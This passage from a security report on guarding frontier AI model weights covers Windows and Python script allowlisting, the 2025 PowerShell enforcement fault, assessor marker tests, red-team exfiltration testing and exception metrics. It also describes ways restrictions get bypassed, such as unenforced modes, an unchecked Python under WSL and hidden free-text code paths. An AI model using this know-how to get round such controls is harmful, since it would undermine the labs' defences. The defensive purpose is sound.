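Faults are also harder to handle in training than in serving. If one of 1,000 serving machines stops working, the service loses 0.1% of its capacity, and engineers can replace the machine without finding out why it failed. In many large training runs, all the machines have to finish each step together, so one stuck machine can hold up the other 999. Restarting won't help if the fault returns an hour later. Engineers may then need a debugger, detailed logs or a measurement that nobody defined beforehand.

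A laboratory can still copy parts of the design, perhaps starting with the machines that serve frontier models, where shells and compilers are easiest to remove. For training, it could define which measurements leave the enclave and keep the detailed logs inside. A program that reported 200 eight-byte values a minute would send out 96 KB an hour, enough to follow the training error and the general health of the run.

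Engineers could also keep a separate diagnostic image with debuggers and profilers. When a machine failed, they would take it out of the run, erase its copy of the weights and restart it with that image. They could then test it freely by running a model with random weights. This should work for many hardware faults and some software crashes.

It won't reproduce a fault that appears only when thousands of machines train the real model. For those cases, the laboratory could let two engineers approve a temporary debugging session inside the enclave, with the output limit still in force. Afterwards, they should restore the machine from its original image, because the next intruder could use any debugger left behind.

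## Controlling PowerShell and other scripts on Windows machines

Frontier weights are mostly stored on Linux clusters, but the engineers who debug and manage those clusters may log in from Windows laptops. A malicious script on one of those laptops could copy the engineer's login keys or misuse an open session.

Windows has a working system for approving scripts, which standard Python on Linux lacks. The main script host, or interpreter, on Windows is PowerShell, a command shell and programming language that administrators use for much of their daily work. PowerShell has worked with Microsoft's application control since version 5.1, released in 2016.

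### How a script host checks a file

Suppose an engineer starts a PowerShell script that collects logs from several machines. If the laptop uses App Control for Business, PowerShell opens the file and passes it to Windows in a call named WldpCanExecuteFile. Windows compares the file with the App Control policy and returns one of three results. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains how PowerShell responds to each:

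- If the policy allows the file, PowerShell runs it with nearly all its usual powers.
- If the result calls for a sandbox, PowerShell runs the file in Constrained Language Mode, which removes many of the language's more powerful features.
- If the policy blocks the file, PowerShell shows an error and doesn't run it.

As on Linux, the interpreter has to enforce the result of the check itself and should pass an open file. According to Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)*, the interpreter should repeat the check each time it opens the file, because approval should end when it closes the file. It can also attach a short explanation, which Windows writes to the event log if the check fails.

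Windows can check text in memory as well as in files, whereas the Linux check needs a file. In principle, notebook software on Windows could submit every cell for checking before running it, though under a strict policy there would be no reason to allow a newly typed one.

For a signed script to run without restrictions, the policy must allow its signer, and the laptop must have the signer's root certificate in its trusted store. According to Microsoft, App Control doesn't need that certificate for ordinary programs. If a laboratory signs its own tools but hasn't installed the certificate, its programs could run normally while its scripts run with restrictions.

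### What happens to an unapproved script

The result depends heavily on which host runs the script. The table shows the outcomes in Microsoft's 2024 guide, with the newer PowerShell behaviour added.

| Script host | Unapproved script under App Control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Runs in Constrained Language Mode, or doesn't run at all in some newer versions | Most everyday commands |
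| Windows Script Host (VBScript and JScript) | Doesn't run | Misuse of approved scripts |
| MSHTA (small applications written as web pages) | Doesn't run, and neither does an approved one | Nothing through this host |
| Command Processor (batch files) | Runs, but App Control checks each program it starts | Any use of an approved program |
| Python | Runs, if the policy allows the interpreter | Anything the user's account can do |

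A trial can disrupt work even in audit mode, which is supposed only to log violations. If the policy includes script enforcement, MSHTA stops running code. The audit policy can also put typed PowerShell commands into Constrained Language Mode if another App Control policy is already enforced. A laboratory should therefore start with a few volunteers' laptops. PowerShell 7.4 and later can log what Constrained Language Mode would have stopped in a script, which gives engineers a list of scripts to fix or approve.

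For batch files, Microsoft recommends blocking the Command Processor or allowing only particular programs to start it. Many installers and developer tools use it, so blocking it completely could cause a lot of trouble. AppLocker's script rules also cover batch files, and a reply on Microsoft's support forum recommends these rules (Huynh, 2025, *Besides using AppLocker, is there any way to block a filetype*).

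Microsoft has since introduced a setting that prevents anyone from changing a batch file while it runs, according to *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7939 (Dev Channel)* (2026). With this setting on, Windows validates the file's signature once instead of before every statement. This suggests that newer versions of Windows check batch files in some way, but Microsoft doesn't promise in the announcement that they block unapproved ones. The setting is off by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Enhanced Security and Performance for Batch and CMD files*.

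### Constrained Language Mode

Most allowlists either allow a program or block it. PowerShell can also run in a restricted mode, so that people still have a useful shell on a locked-down machine, as Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) explains.

In Full Language Mode, PowerShell's normal mode, `[System.Console]::WriteLine("Hello")` prints "Hello". In Constrained Language Mode, the same command produces an error because it directly calls a function in .NET, the Microsoft software platform on which PowerShell runs. `Write-Output "Hello"` works in both modes because it uses one of PowerShell's own commands.

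Constrained Language Mode blocks even a call that displays a greeting, because a script could use the same kind of call to reach Windows functions that put new machine code in memory or interfere with other programs. It allows only an approved set of .NET types and prevents scripts from compiling new code, defining classes or using most COM objects, which are components that let one program control another.

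According to Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017), an unapproved script can still use variables, loops, functions and many built-in commands, and can start other programs that the policy allows. It could therefore read any file that the engineer can read, and probably send it over the network. If the policy allows Python, the script could also use it to run unapproved code without PowerShell's restrictions.

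Constrained Language Mode protects Windows from new machine code much better than it protects an engineer's files. A login key saved on the laptop would still be at risk, which is a good reason to keep such keys on a physical device that they can't be copied from.

PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode is not a security boundary without application control. One line of code can switch a session into the mode, but the user can then open another session without the restrictions. Some organisations have tried to enforce the mode with an environment variable that PowerShell's developers created for testing, but an attacker can change that variable.

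When App Control enforces a policy, PowerShell applies the mode automatically and the testing variable can't override it. The restrictions then also cover administrators, which helps if someone steals an administrator's password. The laboratory should also sign the policy, because an administrator may be able to remove an unsigned one.

### Approving administrators' scripts

Many administration scripts need Full Language Mode, so the laboratory has to approve them. This is far easier than approving research code. If 20 administrators together make 15 changes a week to their shared scripts and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews take two and a half hours a week. The laboratory can sign each reviewed version with a certificate that the policy already trusts, so it doesn't have to update the policy for each change.

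Reviewers should check modules, which are collections of functions that other scripts can use, especially carefully because a flaw in an approved module could let a user run their own code with full powers. Under App Control, a module must list the functions it offers by name, which prevents it from exposing an internal function by accident. Older modules that use wildcards may stop working until someone fixes them.

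Some features of Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's product for detecting attacks on individual machines, use PowerShell scripts that don't work properly unless a policy rule allows them. Microsoft recommends recording who requested such a rule, why, and when to review it. Without a review date, a temporary exception for one broken script could easily remain for years.

Some administrators don't need a general-purpose shell. Just Enough Administration, another PowerShell feature, gives a user a remote session with only the commands for their role. Someone who restarts a service or collects logs could do so without direct access to the machine's files. This suits a Windows server that manages other machines, where the same few tasks recur. It is less suitable for an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault, who would soon need something the session doesn't offer.

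### Scanning scripts with AMSI

Windows can also check whether a script is malicious, rather than whether it is approved. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), introduced with Windows 10, lets a program send content to the machine's antivirus software just before running it. PowerShell, Windows Script Host and Microsoft Office all use it.

Before running a script, PowerShell passes its text to AMSI, and the antivirus software checks it for known or suspicious patterns. If the software identifies the text as malicious, PowerShell refuses to run it. PowerShell also submits typed commands and code that a script builds in memory. This helps with disguised scripts, because an attacker may encode harmful text in the file, but PowerShell has to decode it before running it.

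With AMSI, an engineer can write a new script and run it immediately, without a signature or approval. But AMSI relies on antivirus software to recognise malicious scripts, and a short script that copies files to another server may look just like an ordinary backup. An allowlist would still restrict that script, because nobody had approved it.

AMSI can catch known malware where unapproved code has to run, and it can stop some malicious commands that Constrained Language Mode would permit. But it shouldn't count as evidence that a machine runs only approved code.

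AMSI also depends on the script host to submit the content and act on the result, and attackers have found ways to tamper with this process from inside PowerShell. Standard Python doesn't submit its code to AMSI, although a laboratory could use Python's audit hooks to add this to a custom build.

### The 2025 failure in Windows 11 24H2

In April 2025, Patch My PC, which makes software-updating tools, reported that PowerShell had stopped enforcing part of its restrictions on Windows 11 24H2, released the previous October. The fault affected machines that used AppLocker, the older allowlisting system, and also affected Windows Server 2025.

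The fault was easy to miss because typed commands were still restricted correctly. When Patch My PC's testers typed the "Hello" command above at a PowerShell prompt, PowerShell reported Constrained Language Mode and blocked it. When they ran the same command from a script file in the same session, it ran in Full Language Mode and printed "Hello". On the previous version, Windows 11 23H2, the same AppLocker policy restricted the script as intended.

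An administrator who tested only at the prompt would have concluded that the policy worked, even though an attacker could have used all of PowerShell's features from a script file.

PowerShell cannot query AppLocker directly to find out whether a policy is in force, so it creates two temporary test files and tries to run them, according to Microsoft. If AppLocker restricts the test files, PowerShell turns on Constrained Language Mode. In Windows 11 24H2, PowerShell first called the newer WldpCanExecuteFile function for each script. If that call allowed the script, PowerShell ran it in Full Language Mode without checking AppLocker.

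To confirm the cause, the testers replaced PowerShell's main library with the copy from 23H2, and the restrictions came back. Their explanation relies partly on reverse engineering and conflicts with Microsoft's documentation, which states that PowerShell 5.1 doesn't support the newer call. The testers found that PowerShell 5.1 makes the call whenever it is available in Windows.

Microsoft appears to have fixed the fault in its May 2025 security update. After installing it, Patch My PC found that Windows returned the "sandbox" result for restricted scripts, and PowerShell again ran them in Constrained Language Mode. PowerShell 7, which Microsoft develops separately, needed its own fix. The forum thread *PowerShell constrained language mode doesn't work within scripts* reports that PowerShell 7.4 had the fault even on Windows 11 23H2 and that version 7.4.10 fixed it. Microsoft's *What's New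 in PowerShell 7.5* lists the same fix.

The protection had therefore been missing for about seven months on machines that adopted 24H2 at its release. Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months* traces the first report to a user of a question-and-answer site. An ordinary update to PowerShell caused the failure, without an attack or a change to the AppLocker policy, because the interpreter itself is responsible for enforcement.

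### Choosing between App Control and AppLocker

Microsoft recommends App Control and now gives AppLocker only security fixes. App Control can report its policy directly to PowerShell, which avoids the test files. Microsoft also treats App Control as a security feature under its rules for deciding which flaws to fix. These are strong reasons to choose App Control for laptops that can reach a weight enclave.

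AppLocker is still useful alongside App Control because it can apply different rules to different users. A laboratory could use App Control for the basic allowlist and AppLocker to stop most staff from running batch files.

Both systems will soon have to work with a different default version of PowerShell. *PowerShell 7 is coming to Windows* (Helmick, 2026) announced in November that the next release of Windows would include PowerShell 7. Microsoft has deprecated version 5.1, and PowerShell 7 will replace it as the default, according to *The next version of Windows will be the first to ship with* (Bowden, 2026). The latest release, 7.7, strengthens Constrained Language Mode, according to *PowerShell v7.7 GA release and the end of the MSI installer?* (Veenstra, 2026).

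These changes should improve security in the long run, but some machines will probably have both versions for a while. Engineers need to test their policy with each version, using both script files and typed commands.

### Python on Windows

A version of Python for Windows could use the same system as PowerShell. Microsoft's *WLDP Host GUIDs* lists the identifiers that script hosts use when they check a file, including one for Python and one for JavaScript programs such as Node.js. But Microsoft can reserve an identifier that no interpreter uses, and no widely available Python build for Windows appears to make the check.

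According to Python's manual, Windows users can get Python from its developers or from several other distributors. A laboratory would have to ask the supplier of each version it allows whether that version blocks unapproved scripts, or test it with one. The laboratory could also build its own Python and have the file-opening hook call App Control, much as a custom build on Linux can call the kernel. That is a lot of maintenance for a laptop whose user may only need Python occasionally.

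Windows checks the compiled parts of Python packages. textslashplain's *Smart App Control* (2026) explains that Smart App Control, a related Windows feature, verifies the signatures of all code modules, including shared libraries. Under a strict policy, a useful numerical package might fail to load because its compiled library is unsigned, while a malicious script in plain Python would still run. A researcher who saw the package fail could reasonably assume that Windows was also checking their Python code.

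Like Sophos, MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends blocking Python where nobody needs it. This should work for many administrators, who can do their daily tasks with signed PowerShell scripts.

Researchers will find the policy harder to work with, though they can often edit code on a laptop and run it in the research environment. They would lose quick local tests and some features of their code editors. The policy would also have to deal with Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs a Linux environment on a Windows machine. Otherwise a researcher could install a Linux version of Python there, and App Control wouldn't check the interpreter or its scripts.

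If researchers need Python locally, confining it is more practical than approving every script. Microsoft's *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) describes a Windows sandbox that does this. The laboratory should keep login keys and open cluster sessions outside the sandbox. People who run a lot of unreviewed code locally could use a second laptop that has no access to the weight enclave.

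## Testing whether the gap is closed

A laboratory may tell an outside assessor that only approved code can read its frontier weights. The written policy might require this without the machines enforcing it, so the assessor has to decide how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* grades evidence by quality. Running a harmless program to see whether a control stops it gives excellent evidence. Reading the settings on the system itself gives good evidence, a report or screenshot of them is fair, and a policy document or an administrator's word is poor. Nearly everything a laboratory can send by email is fair or poor evidence, so the assessor needs access to the machines.

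### Evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What to check | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement settings on live machines | Whether the allowlist blocks or only logs, and whether the process that reads the weights has both Linux script settings on and locked | A configuration file from the build system |
| Approved interpreters | Each one's hash, the machines that have it, and the rule that covers its scripts | "Python: approved", with no script rule |
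| Exceptions | Scope, reason, owner and end date | An exception that belongs to a whole team and has no end date |
| Refusals | The file, time and user for each one | No refusals for months |

A tool should read the settings from every machine, because a sample can easily miss a few bad ones. If 10% of the machines only log violations, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%. At SL3, RAND also recommends frequently comparing machines with an approved baseline copy, which catches honest mistakes as well as break-ins.

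The assessor should also compare the list of interpreters with what is on the disks of a few machines.

An empty refusal log may mean that nobody tried to run anything unapproved, or that the logging is broken. A deliberate test can show which.

### A harmless test for each route

The test code should do nothing except prove that it ran. A short script that writes a random string to a temporary file is enough. Using a new string each time makes each test easy to find in the logs.

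A missing marker doesn't prove that the control worked, because the script may have run but failed to write to a read-only folder. The assessor should first run a signed copy of the same script, which should write the marker. If the control works, the unsigned copy should then leave no marker, and the log should show a refusal.

Outer controls can also keep a test from reaching the inner ones. If the cluster rejects an unsigned job, the script never reaches Python, and the assessor doesn't learn whether Python would have run it. RAND recommends independent layers of security from SL3 upwards, each able to hold if all the others fail, and testing each one separately. Engineers can do this on a spare machine that has the enclave's software and a model with random weights, letting the marker past the outer checks one at a time.

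| Route | Test with the enclave's software | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script file | Start the approved Python with the marker script, then have a signed test program import it as a module | Python refuses it both times | The marker appears either time |
| Standard input | Send the script's text to Python from another program | Python refuses the text | The marker appears |
| Notebook cell | Search for notebook software and try to send the marker as a cell | No notebook kernel is available | The cell runs |
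| Checkpoint | Give each approved program a pickle file that writes the marker when loaded | The program rejects the file without running its instructions | The marker appears, even if the program then reports an error |
| Compiled kernel | Have a signed test program request a new kernel that fills a small array with a known number | The job stops or uses an approved kernel | The unapproved kernel fills the array |

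The kernel test needs a signed program because an unsigned one would fail the script check first. It also needs an empty cache, or the job may reuse a kernel that somebody compiled earlier. If the laboratory uses signed caches, the assessor should alter one cached file and check that the job rejects it.

Most of these markers should run in the research environment, since it exists to run this kind of code. The exception is the checkpoint, which PyTorch should reject if the laboratory forces weights-only loading there. The assessor can have each test also try to open a decoy weight file in the enclave and contact a test server outside the network. The environment passes if both attempts fail and the marker disappears with the sandbox. It fails if either attempt succeeds, or if the marker appears on the host or in the next job.

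Testers should also run the cell in an isolated notebook session for interpretability. The session passes if the cell's full text reaches a log on another machine and the output limit counts all data that leaves the session. It fails if the cell can change the log or send out data that the limit doesn't count.

On Windows laptops, the assessor should run the marker both as a PowerShell script file and as typed commands, then repeat the test with Python. An unapproved PowerShell script may still run in Constrained Language Mode, so the test should include a harmless command that the mode ought to block.

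Some of these tests need little preparation. According to the Linux kernel's description of the two script settings, an ordinary user can turn them on, so an assessor doesn't need administrator rights to check whether a copy of Python obeys them. Once engineers have written the full set of tests, they can run them automatically after every software update.

### How Australia assesses application control

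The Essential Eight are eight basic security measures, including application control, the Australian government's term for allowlisting. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) sets three levels for each measure, plus a Level Zero for organisations that don't reach the first. The table shows the application control requirements in the November 2023 version. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

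| Level | Machines added | Main requirements added |
|---|---|---|
| One | Workstations | Allow only approved programs, libraries, scripts and installers in user profiles and temporary folders |
| Two | Internet-facing servers | Cover all other folders, use Microsoft's block list, check the rules every year, and log allowed and blocked runs centrally |
| Three | Other servers | Control drivers and block those known to be vulnerable |

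The requirement covers scripts from Level One, which is clearer than NIST's wording, which makes covering them optional. To test it, the assessor tries to run harmless files of 14 types from a user's folders and the operating system's temporary folders. If any of them runs, application control is ineffective and the organisation can't claim the level.

The script types in that test are PowerShell, batch, VBScript and JavaScript, but not Python files or notebooks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* describes a similar list as non-exhaustive, so an assessor can add Python, and should at an AI laboratory. Otherwise the laboratory could pass without closing the interpreter gap.

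The levels also cover machines in an awkward order for a laboratory. A training cluster that nobody can reach directly from the internet is one of the "other servers", which need application control only at Level Three, so a laboratory could truthfully claim Level Two without any allowlist on the machines that hold its weights.

One of the Level Three checks could also give a false pass. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Example Essential Eight assessment test plan* (2025) tests PowerShell by running a command that displays its language mode. That command would have missed the 2025 Windows 11 fault if typed at a prompt, because the fault affected only script files.

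The directorate accepts that Level Three won't stop attackers who are willing to put in enough time, money and effort. For a frontier laboratory, the most useful part of the Essential Eight is its assessment method, with its grades of evidence and live tests. Reaching Level Three is fairly weak evidence of protection against an intelligence agency.

### Repeated attempts to extract the weights

Marker tests cover only the routes someone has listed. At SL4, RAND adds two kinds of test for any way out of the protected environment, both starting from inside it.

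One automated test runs software inside the environment that continually tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet, a method sometimes called blue-dye testing. If the server receives a message, the isolation has failed, even if nobody yet knows how. The software should carry random data, never real weights, and engineers should review and sign it like any other program in the enclave. A laboratory could also have it send as much random data as possible through the permitted connection to check that the output limit holds.

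The other test is manual. A team starts with access to the server that stores the weights and looks for ways to get information out. People can combine weaknesses that a fixed program would not try together, such as a diagnostic log and a backup service that copies it elsewhere. RAND's red-teaming measures for SL3 include an elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. At SL4, the team also needs experience with capable foreign intelligence services.

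Automated attempts to bypass the allowlist can run every day with almost no effect on research. Manual attempts take skilled people weeks and may need an unused part of the cluster. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another team might have succeeded. The assessor should therefore ask what access the team had, how long it worked, and whether engineers closed the routes it found.

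### Exceptions that end

Every large laboratory will need some exceptions, for example when an urgent repair depends on a module that nobody has signed yet. The Australian guide allows them if the organisation records their scope and reason, adds controls that give equivalent protection, and has someone with the proper authority accept the remaining risk. No approval may last more than a year.

In one of the guide's examples, an organisation had a low-risk server that it couldn't patch. It named a risk owner, added strong protections and planned to retire the server within two months, and the assessor let it keep its maturity level. In another, an organisation decided that adding multi-factor authentication to a cloud service wasn't worth the effort or the users' complaints, so it simply accepted the risk and lost its maturity level.

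A year seems far too long for an exception covering code that can read frontier weights. A laboratory could set a limit of 30 days and have the allowlist rule expire automatically, so that the exception continues only if someone decides to renew it. The rule should identify one file by its hash and apply to as few machines as possible. If it covers a folder, other people will soon start putting their own scripts there.

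Anthropic's 2025 plan to reduce exceptions and bypasses also called for better metrics to ensure exceptions end on time, and a shorter cycle for discovering and treating new risks. These aims are sensible, but Anthropic didn't set targets for them, so they don't show how many exceptions remained or how long they lasted.

### Measuring coverage and delay

The three measures below are proposals, not established standards.

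| Proposed measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed share | Jobs that read weights and started from a signed release, divided by all jobs that read weights | One signed program may run anything its users give it |
| Number and age of exceptions | Count those in force and measure each from its first approval | One broad exception may matter more than 20 narrow ones |
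| Approval delay | Time from a researcher's final code change to the first approved run | A good median can hide a few very long waits |

The total number of jobs should come from the weight storage's access log, because the scheduler's records won't include jobs that avoided the normal scheduler, which are the kind the measure is meant to catch. If 2,000 jobs read the weights in a week and 1,940 started from signed releases, the share is 97%, but the other 60 still need an explanation.

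The laboratory should publish the age of its oldest exception as well as the average age. If 39 exceptions are ten days old and one is 400 days old, the average is just under 20 days. Renewing an exception shouldn't reset its age.

The delay measure is meant to protect research speed, but it also matters for security. Suppose half of all changes run within three hours, but one in ten takes more than four days. The researchers waiting on those slowest changes have the strongest reason to look for a way round the system. The target delay can't be zero, because RAND's SL4 includes a deliberate 24-hour wait for changes to the code that gives access to the weights. It would make sense to report those changes separately.

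### How a programme can look complete

Leaving allowlisting permanently in audit mode is probably the easiest failure to miss, because the dashboard shows full coverage and the logs keep recording events even though nothing is blocked. DeepStrike, a security testing company, lists audit-only deployment and broad allow rules among the common gaps. A marker test reveals audit mode in a minute. Preventing it requires a date for enforcement and a person who has to explain any delay.

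Another laboratory might enforce its allowlist strictly but approve Python with no rule for the scripts it runs. The assessor should ask which control covers each interpreter's scripts, and run the marker through any interpreter that lacks such a control.

Exceptions tend to spread. According to the Australian guide, assessors have found exceptions that administrators added to "get things working" and never removed. In a laboratory, one team might get permission to run unsigned diagnostic scripts from a shared folder, and five other teams might be using the folder a year later. The exception register would still show a single entry, but the folder's access logs would show who depends on it.

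Researchers can also avoid slow approvals without breaking a rule. Someone might add a free-text formula setting to a signed program, then use it to run new code for months. The signed share would stay at 97%, or even rise. A single general-purpose release that accounts for a large share of the jobs is one sign of this. The assessor can put the marker into each of that release's free-text settings and check whether the marker runs.

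Other workarounds, such as copying a compressed model into the research environment or asking a friend to approve a change without reading it, leave less evidence. Interviews are good for finding these workarounds, though they are poor evidence that a control works. Researchers are more likely to be honest if the assessor asks which approvals are too slow and promises not to punish anyone for the answer. The laboratory then has to speed up those approvals, or the same workarounds will probably return after the assessor leaves.
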